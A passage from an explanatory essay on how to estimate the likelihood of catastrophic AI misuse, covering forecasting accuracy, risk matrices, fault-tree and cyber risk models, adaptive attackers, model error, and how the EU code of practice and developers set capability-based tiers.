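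Forecasts over a shorter period did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close. The large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error is concerning because hacking is one of the skills that a misuse tier is supposed to track.

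Forecasts of AI's practical effects have sometimes been too high, so these examples don't justify adjusting every forecast of AI risk upwards. Before the laboratory trial with novices, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the group with AI to finish the three core tasks, but 5% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%, though these groups were small. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters have tended to underestimate what models can do on tests and, at least in the novice trial, to overestimate what people can do with them. The frequency of catastrophic misuse depends on both, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

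### Why a good record says little about one in a million

Tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that question.

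Suppose two forecasters assess an attack that does not happen, and one gives it a probability of one in a million while the other gives it one in 1,000. In the IEC matrix, the first forecast is at the bottom of Class II and the second is a hundred times above the Class I boundary. Yet their Brier scores differ by only about 0.000001. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* treats a gap of 0.017 as roughly a year of progress in AI forecasting. The difference between the two forecasters is 17,000 times smaller, and ordinary luck on the other questions would outweigh it.

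A logarithmic score penalizes each forecaster by −ln of the probability they gave to the outcome. It separates the two forecasters better if the attack occurs, when the first would lose 13.8 points and the second 6.9. As long as the attack doesn't occur, their scores stay almost equal.

Another test is calibration, which checks whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Two hundred such forecasts are enough for a rough check. For probabilities of one in a million, the rule of three applies again. An evaluator would need about 300,000 independent forecasts, with none of the events occurring, just to show that the true rate was below one in 100,000. A forecaster answering 300 questions a year would need 1,000 years to make that many forecasts.

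Forecasters who answer checkable questions accurately still disagree about questions that cannot be checked. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who predicted the trial most accurately. Their median estimate for the outbreak was 0.18%, not far from the full group's 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

People also handle very small probabilities inconsistently. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk, describes research showing that people usually treat a tiny chance as zero but greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it. A survey question about an epidemic makes people think about such a chance, so the answers may be too high, though nobody knows by how much. A true figure a hundred times lower than the median of 0.3% would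 still be Class I, but one a thousand times lower would be Class II.

AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems do about as well as the best human forecasters on an ongoing test. This makes it practical to ask thousands of questions about misuse and repeat them every week, but probability estimates near one in a million are still just as hard to check.

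An expert's estimate near one in a million is credible to the extent that it rests on a well-understood mechanism, as lottery odds do. A ticket with six numbers out of 49 has a 1 in 13,983,816 chance of winning the jackpot, and anyone can calculate this without seeing a draw because the mechanism is known.

### How people read the words and the matrix

Experts in workshops often choose a likelihood category by its name, and readers then interpret the name for themselves. The best evidence on how readers do this comes from climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "unlikely" as below 33%, "very unlikely" as below 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as below 1%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from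 the reports expressed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very unlikely" as more likely than its definition allows. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the official meaning.

The words in the IEC matrix are even harder to interpret, since "remote" means between one in a million and one in 100,000 per year under the usual ranges. A reader who takes it to mean 5% overestimates the probability by a factor of at least 5,000. Specialists could misunderstand one another just as badly, because an annual probability of 0.3%, the median in both epidemic surveys, is "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's vocabulary and "frequent" in the IEC's. The obvious remedy is to print the range in every row, but Budescu and colleagues tested ranges in whole percentages, and people may find one in a million harder to grasp.

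The accuracy of verbal forecasts is also difficult to measure. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* partly solves this by having readers infer the probability that a text implies and an evaluator score their estimate. The method worked well enough to apply to fourteen documents on complex political subjects, but it scores readers' interpretation of the forecast, which may differ from what the forecaster meant.

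*How People Understand Risk Matrices, and How Matrix Design Can Improve their Use* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which some people saw risks in a matrix and others read the same information as text. The matrix was not always better. It was easier to understand when the labels on its axes showed that the steps were unequal, for example by rising in multiples, and weaker evidence favoured drawing the larger bands as larger cells. These results support the logarithmic scales that critics of matrices recommend on mathematical grounds, provided the labels make the scale clear.

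Better labels did not change how participants chose to reduce a risk. With every matrix design, they preferred to reduce its impact rather than its likelihood. For catastrophic misuse, most of what an AI developer can do reduces likelihood, by making an attack harder to carry out. If officials share the participants' preference, they may undervalue such measures even when they read the matrix correctly.

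### The case for asking anyway

A regulator who treats a deployment as Class III implies that it will contribute to a catastrophe less than once in a million years, even if no one writes that estimate down. Writing it down at least lets critics examine it.

Conditional forecasts can be checked for consistency. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI passes the virology test must think AI has at most a 20% chance of passing, because a higher chance would push the overall figure above 0.3%. Anyone who thinks a pass is more likely has to change one of the two forecasts. Group medians need not obey this rule exactly, but individual answers should, and an interviewer can return inconsistent ones to the forecaster.

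Forecasters can also say in advance how new evidence would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked how the outbreak risk would change if somebody repeated the laboratory trial with newer models. The median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half of those with AI succeeded. Before running the trial, a developer could commit to stricter safeguards if it produced such results, which would make an unwelcome outcome harder to explain away.

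Even rough expert estimates can also help a regulator judge whether safeguards are worth their cost. Experts in the 2025 survey estimated that private weights, defences against bypassing and DNA screening would together reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this would avert 850 expected deaths a year, worth £1.7 billion at £2 million per death. If the experts' risk estimates were all ten times too high, the measures would still be worth £170 million a year.

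Outsiders can challenge an estimate more effectively when they can see the reasons behind it. In Parry and colleagues' second survey, the range of answers narrowed considerably, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may have been conformity. Published reasons would help readers judge how much, but in biology they may also help an attacker. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of the 169-participant existential risk tournament collected forecasts of catastrophic pathogens without written reasons because they feared the discussion would produce dangerous information. A regulator that relied on such forecasts to set tiers would need reviewers with security clearance to question the experts in private.

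## What risk models built from chains of events add

To build a risk model, analysts divide a catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. Survey respondents, by contrast, usually give a single probability for the whole catastrophe. Each step is more common than the catastrophe, so evidence about it is easier to find, and critics can dispute one estimate without rejecting the others. Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power works this way, and several researchers have now tried it on AI.

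### Fault trees and event trees

Analysts usually draw two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts from an initiating event and works forwards, branching wherever a safeguard could work or fail. A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to its causes. In a fault tree, an OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all the causes must occur together.

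Take Lundteigen's tank again, with pressure that exceeds the design limit 0.2 times a year. An automatic shut-off is the first protection and a relief valve the second. The shut-off fails if its sensor, its controller or its valve fails, so an OR gate joins the three. If their probabilities of failure are 0.004, 0.001 and 0.005, and they fail independently, then

P(shut-off fails) = 1 − (0.996 × 0.999 × 0.995) ≈ 0.01.

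With two complete and independent shut-offs, both would have to fail (an AND gate), which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The event tree for the original design starts with excess pressure, which occurs 0.2 times a year. If the shut-off fails once in a hundred demands and the relief valve once in twenty, the tank bursts 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0001 times a year. If one burst in ten ignites, there is an explosion on average once in 100,000 years.

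An attack can be modelled in the same way. Suppose there is one serious attempt a year to build and use a weapon with a model's help. The attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past the model's safeguards, then a one-in-twenty chance of obtaining the materials, a one-in-fifty chance of making a weapon that works, and a one-in-ten chance of using it before the police intervene. The frequency of success is

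1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per year,

which is exactly on the boundary between Class I and Class II. Each probability must be conditional on success at the earlier steps. All of these figures are invented, whereas an engineer could look up the figures for the tank.

### How uncertain inputs widen the answer

An honest assessor would give ranges, for example 0.1 to 10 attempts a year and a chance of success per attempt between one in a million and one in 10,000. Multiplying these gives an annual probability between one in ten million, at the bottom of Class III, and one in 1,000, a hundred times the Class I boundary.

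Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme if the errors are independent. Analysts usually allow for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies them and repeats the process thousands of times. This example is simple enough to solve directly. Assume that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve and that each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The 90% range for the result then runs from about four in ten million to 2.6 in 10,000 per year, a factor of about 670. The probability of each class is:

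| Class | Probability that the true frequency is in it |
|---|---|
| I | 50% |
| II | 38% |
| III | 11% |
| IV | 1% |

The median is one in 100,000 per year, but the mean is seven times higher because the largest values dominate it. A regulator concerned with expected deaths should use the mean, which puts the risk in Class I.

Adding detail to the model does not necessarily narrow the range. If the assessor replaces the chance of success with four steps, each uncertain by a factor of ten from end to end, the combined range is still a factor of 100 when the errors are independent. If the assessor is too optimistic about all four steps for the same reason, the range could be a factor of 10,000. Better evidence on one input may also leave the range wide. Even with independent errors, knowing the number of attempts to within a factor of two either way would leave the result uncertain by a factor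 of about 120.

### A risk matrix designed for AI

The use of established risk methods for frontier AI "remains comparatively limited", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. One exception it cites is *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an assessment procedure and a risk matrix. Assessors go through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the ways it can act on the world and the parts of society it could harm. They trace paths from the system to a harm, using event trees to work forwards and fault trees to work backwards, and then estimate each step. For example, they might multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows.

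Results from other tests can be used as evidence for the step they concern. If testers posing as attackers bypassed a filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence for the step where a user gets past the safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues ask only for broad bands of likelihood, because they regard exact probabilities for unprecedented events as falsely precise. The likelihood covers a stated period, such as one year or five. The table below shows how likelihood and the number of deaths determine a risk level from 0 to 9. The severity scale also has equivalents for economic, environmental and other damage.

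| Likelihood level and its lower limit | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7: 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6: 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5: 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4: 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3: 1 in a million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2: 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
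| 1: 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0: "provably impossible" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six severity levels solve much of the problem with the IEC matrix, which puts every accident with multiple deaths in one column. The levels also widen as severity rises. The second starts at 20 times as many deaths as the first, and the sixth at about 140 times as many as the fifth. Wisakanto and colleagues derive the limits by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on), to reflect how harm from AI can cascade through society.

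Multiplying the lower limits for probability and deaths in each cell gives a simple test of the ranking. A 10% chance of 700 deaths means 70 expected deaths and scores 7, while a one-in-10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths means 350 expected deaths but scores 6. At the lower limits, this fivefold reversal is the largest in the table, and risks two or more levels apart are always in the right order. Inside the cells the errors can be much larger, because the second risk's cell extends almost to a one-in-1,000 chance of 500 million deaths, which would mean nearly 500,000 expected deaths but still score 6.

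The reversal looks more like a side effect of fitting whole numbers to uneven bands than a deliberate choice. The 7 breaks a pattern, since the top two likelihood levels share a score in each of the two columns to its left. If they shared a score of 6 in this column too, the reversal would disappear. The choice could still be deliberate, since a decision maker might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster with a one-in-ten chance, which may well happen while the people responsible are still in office. But Wisakanto and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that even very small probabilities of global catastrophe deserve attention because of the expected harm, which is a reason against that extra weight. The appendix containing the table includes no reasons for individual scores.

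The last column matters more for catastrophic misuse. Any likelihood above the "provably impossible" row puts a global catastrophe at level 6 or higher. An attack that would kill 500 million people and has a one-in-50-million chance of happening per year falls in Class IV of the IEC matrix, while this table gives it the same level as a one-in-100 chance of 700 deaths. The score is defensible, since the expected deaths are 10 and 7. But the column has only four levels for likelihoods that differ by a factor of up to 100 million, so in practice it screens almost entirely on severity.

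The scale also has a gap between level 1, which stops at one in 100 million, and level 0, which starts at one in a trillion. An assessor who believes the chance of a global catastrophe is one in ten billion has no row to use, and would have to score it 6 under level 1 or 0 under level 0.

The workbook that accompanies the method reports the highest level among the scenarios and does not add up their probabilities. This prevents an average from hiding a serious risk, but it also means that splitting a hazard into many scenarios can lower the reported level. For example, a one-in-20,000 chance of 700 deaths is level 3, but if that risk were split into a hundred equal scenarios, each would be level 1. In the table's last column, the same split lowers the level only from 7 to 6.

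### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

More detailed models exist for cyberattacks, where analysts at least have records of ordinary crime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the method in full. Each model calculates

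expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and advice from specialists. To estimate an attack's probability of success, they listed the tactics it needs, such as gaining entry or moving through a network, from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue. They then multiplied the probabilities that each tactic would succeed if the one before it had. They rejected full attack trees, which map every route through a particular network, because such detailed data are sparse and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers.

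The researchers then linked each factor to AI capability using the Cybench hacking test and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They asked experts, in effect, how many attackers there would be, or how often a tactic would succeed, if AI could solve a given task and all easier ones. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for a single kind of attack. Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached took part, and they covered only ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds.

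AI at the level of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing. AI able to solve every task in both tests raised it further. No single factor drove the increase across all the models. The expected loss fell for espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the simulated estimates. The original estimates had long upper tails, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowered the mean even where they expected little change.

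The human experts agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on the number of attackers and the damage, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the AI became more capable. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is the full width of Class II. The human distribution was also so skewed that its mean was above the middle half of the results.

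Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers, which they present as a starting point for criticism. They think the models are more useful for comparing options, such as which step of an attack defenders should try to block first. This is plausible, because an error in the estimated number of attackers cancels out when an analyst compares two safeguards against the same attack.

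The models provide little information for the catastrophic column of a matrix, because they measure harm in dollars and the experts estimated average damage without modelling rare, extreme losses separately. A deeper problem, as Murray and colleagues point out, is that if an attack does not yet occur, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. Multiplying zero by an uplift of ten still gives zero, so analysts would have to estimate the absolute number of attempts instead. Like most uplift trials in biology, the models also assume that attackers have full use of the AI.

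### Attackers who respond to defences

Attackers look for the unprotected part of a plant, whereas protecting one part does not make a pressure valve elsewhere more likely to fail. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a formula that US agencies used to rank terrorist targets. Like the misuse models above, it multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the harm it would do. Among other faults, the formula ignores correlations between these factors. Suppose a site is poorly guarded on 10% of days and an attacker strikes on 10% of days. The formula gives a successful attack on 1% of days, but an attacker who can tell which days the site is poorly guarded will succeed on 10%.

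AI services also differ in how strong their safeguards are. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of four models and a 50% chance on a fifth, equally capable one. The average is about 11%, but an informed attacker will choose the fifth model and have a 50% chance. Strengthening the other four would not lower that chance, while making the fifth as secure as the others would cut it to 1%. The risk of each deployment depends on which others are available, so a regulator cannot simply assess them one at a time and add up the results.

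In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) show that publishing a ranking of likely attacks can change which attacks occur. If attackers avoid the attacks ranked most likely because they expect strong defences there, the ranking becomes wrong as soon as they read it. If they copy the attack that the defender thinks most likely to succeed, any ranking, even a random one, will appear accurate.

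Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one target and cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both and cut the deaths at either to 200,000. An ordinary risk assessment predicts attack B, so the defender should concentrate on it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and will switch to A if it would not. The expected number of lives saved is then:

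| Defence | Calculation | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on B | 0.6 × 900,000 | 540,000 |
| Protect both | 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 | 576,000 |

Protecting both is better, even though the defender's original probabilities were correct. If the attacker could learn nothing more, concentrating on B would save 540,000 lives and protecting both would save 480,000. The best decision therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which multiplying the probabilities does not account for.

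Brown and Cox were answering a defence of the formula by Ezell and colleagues, who considered expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues also argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows, whether the hazard is a terrorist or an earthquake. That is true of the assessor's beliefs, but a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a city's defences by changing plans. Brown and Cox recommend including the attacker's decisions and future information in the model, or choosing the defence whose worst expected result is least bad across all plausible attack probabilities. Cox similarly suggests models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. Either method could help a regulator choose safeguards without first settling on one frequency, although a matrix would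 still need that frequency to assign a class.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that models of cyberattacks built on past data quickly become obsolete as attackers adjust to new defences. Murray and colleagues modelled attackers' use of AI but left out new defences because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders.

### Shared causes and missing scenarios

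Multiplying average probabilities can badly underestimate a risk if the same cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several steps. Suppose an attack has four steps and 1% of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers have a 50% chance of completing each step, and the rest have a 1% chance. The average chance per step across all attackers is 1.49%, and raising that to the fourth power gives about one in 20 million. But a skilled attacker has a one-in-sixteen chance of completing all four steps, so the true average is about one in 1,600, nearly 13,000 times higher. With one attempt a year, the risk is Class IV by the first estimate and Class I by the true average.

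An analyst who knows about a shared cause can model it, in this case by building separate trees for skilled and unskilled attackers. Conditional probabilities also work if experts estimate them correctly, accounting for the fact that attackers who complete the first step are more likely to be skilled. Murray and colleagues use conditional probabilities and also link the steps to the same test scores, which captures some of the dependence. Wisakanto and colleagues tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps, but they say correlated failures across several AI systems still need better methods.

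The total from a set of event trees covers only the paths that analysts drew, so it is too low if they missed any. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and removed those they judged unrealistic, such as attacks on critical infrastructure by amateurs. This kept the work manageable, but AI might cause the greatest change by making such attacks possible. Murray and colleagues accept that wholly new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

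Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce this problem by making assessors work through a broad taxonomy, though this means examining each path in less depth. They acknowledge that their method cannot fully deal with unknown dangers. An assessor could also add an allowance for unknown scenarios. If the known scenarios add up to two in a million per year and probably cover half of the risk, the total is four in a million per year. However, there is no evidence that the known scenarios cover half of the risk.

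### When the model itself is wrong

Even a complete model with carefully chosen inputs may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability of a catastrophe X is really

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the risk, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. If these are yearly figures, the correction moves the risk from Class IV to just inside Class II.

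However small the calculated probability, the total cannot be lower than the second term, which is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If the chance of a flaw is one in 1,000, the reader can place a risk in Class IV only if they are confident that the catastrophe would have less than a one-in-10,000 chance per year even if the argument failed.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can occur in the background theory, the model or the calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons but got fifteen because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

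Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the chance of a disaster from an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion for each year that a collider at Brookhaven operated. The argument had about thirty steps, and if each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. After the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found a flaw. The analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw proved harmless, though nobody could have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's spoken estimate of less than one in 10⁴⁰ for the later Large Hadron Collider.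 An estimate that small gives no extra assurance of safety unless the argument behind it is almost as unlikely to be wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, so a flaw is not just as likely to mean that the true risk is lower. They also deny that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can rule out every error. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they reply, and not dropping it would be just as likely to cause a disaster. Even if there were a 90% chance that their own paper was wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

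Allowing for the possibility that a risk model is wrong hardly changes a large estimate. It might raise a 10% chance of disaster to 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. A risk model can therefore give a good reason to treat a deployment as Class I, but it is much less able to justify Class IV. If a developer calculates a risk of one in 100 million per year, a regulator might still see a 10% chance that the model is flawed and a yearly risk of one in 10,000 in that case. The combined risk is then about one in 100,000 per year, on the boundary of Class I.

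Independent arguments can together support a lower risk estimate. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Physicists could support their calculations with evidence that stars and planets have survived billions of years of high-energy cosmic ray collisions. AI developers have no comparable evidence, and two models of misuse are hardly independent if they use the same experts and the same guess about the number of attackers.

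Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. Analysts can test a cyber risk model this way every year, because ransomware losses are large enough to measure. A model of attacks that kill millions would have to predict something more frequent, such as the number of people police catch trying to obtain dangerous materials. A wrong prediction would show that the model is bad, but a correct one would leave the final steps of the attack untested.

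## How the EU code and AI developers set their tiers

Regulators and AI developers have had to sort models into tiers without a reliable estimate of how often catastrophic misuse will occur. Most of them base the tiers on capability and require stronger safeguards once a model can do something sufficiently dangerous. Likelihood still appears in their rules and reports, usually in words rather than as a number, but it rarely decides the tier.

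### Likelihood and capability in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most advanced models on the market. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts, describes one way to fulfil those duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In April 2026 the Commission's list of signatories did not include Meta or the large Chinese developers.

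The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that deals with catastrophic risks. A provider has to list its model's systemic risks, write scenarios for each, collect evidence, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the process.

Under Measure 3.4, the provider must estimate "the probability and severity of harm" but can choose the format. The code's examples are a single score such as "moderate", a matrix entry that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a matrix with ranges of percentages and euros. A risk matrix is therefore accepted, but the code does not prescribe its rows, columns or classes.

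Measure 4.1 requires the provider to define measurable tiers for each risk, based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider may also build risk estimates into the tiers. It can use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, or loss of human control. Most catastrophic misuse would involve weapons or hacking, so the provider must use capability tiers for the risks whose likelihood is hardest to estimate.

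A provider must therefore estimate likelihood and take the estimate into account, but it can define its tiers without using likelihood. This limits the damage from vague estimates. A provider could rate an AI-assisted pandemic as "unlikely", but the code gives no range for that word. The UN climate panel's definition would cover an annual probability of 30%, which is more than 300 times the threshold for "frequent" in the IEC matrix. The code's example with percentages is not much clearer, because it gives no time period. If the tier depended on such an estimate, two providers with the same model and the same beliefs could put the model in different tiers because they used words differently.

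The estimate becomes more important after a model has passed a dangerous threshold. The provider also has to justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. This is easy for a model too weak to help with a weapon, since it adds nothing to the danger. Once a model is strong enough to help, the argument depends on how well the safeguards work and how many people will try to get past them. The code sets no frequency limit to check that argument against.

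Under Measure 4.1, providers must apply their criteria with a safety margin, which should allow for later improvements in the model, tests that understate what it can do, and safeguards that attackers might circumvent. Suppose a provider sets a tier at 60% on a test of hacking tasks and its model scores 48%. If earlier tests understated what users could achieve by up to ten points, and new tools might add another five before the next assessment, the provider should treat the score as 63% and apply the stricter safeguards. A margin of fifteen points is workable, but a margin on the frequency of attacks would have to cover errors of a factor of ten or a hundred, enough to cross several classes of the IEC matrix.

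The code also requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and combined forecasts made with other providers. Because the estimates are about capabilities rather than attacks, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the rules, can compare them with events within a year or two. Biosecurity experts predicted that AI would match top virologists at least five years later than it did, which suggests that the first estimates under the code will need wide ranges.

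### The first months of enforcement

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require corrective measures. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models carry systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative.

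Access to documents will not make the tiers comparable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office must enforce definitions that providers partly write themselves. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible while leaving providers free to make them. The taxonomy would help the Office see why two companies put similar models in different tiers, but it would not show which company was right.

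*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), finds the same difficulty in biology, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The paper adds that evaluations have focused on ordinary public release and have less consistently covered arrangements such as trusted access programmes, which offer a model to selected users on different terms. The model may have the same capabilities in both cases, but the users and safeguards differ.

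Competition between developers also affects the tiers. Some developers' frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company go ahead with a more capable model if a competitor has already deployed a potentially unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office told signatories at a July 2026 meeting to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

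A reasonable argument for such clauses is that holding back a model does little to protect anyone if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. However, small increases in risk add up when each developer measures its own against the latest baseline. If each new release raised the frequency of successful attacks by 20% over what existing models allowed, ten releases would multiply it by about six, even though no single release had looked important. The code itself makes a similar comparison for security, exempting a model from the rules against theft if it is less capable than a model anyone can download. That exemption is easier to defend, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model.

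### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The code's preference for capability tiers has support in the research literature. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving a novice usable instructions for a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a rule that a deployment must not raise the annual chance of a given disaster by more than 0.01 percentage points. The boundaries between the classes of the IEC matrix are risk thresholds.

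Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to harm. Thresholds based on it also go out of date quickly. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to five to fifteen providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and explore alternatives based on capabilities. Koessler and colleagues would use computation only as an initial filter.

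Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly limit the harm that society cares about. A capability matters only because of the harm it could lead to. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company sets its biological and hacking thresholds separately, it could unknowingly accept one expected death a year from one danger and a hundred from the other, and then spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that a result is acceptable after seeing it.

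However, they also note that the risk is hard to estimate. One reason is that developers know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about malicious groups. Capability tests have validity problems too, but Koessler and colleagues judge the test results to be significantly less uncertain than risk estimates.

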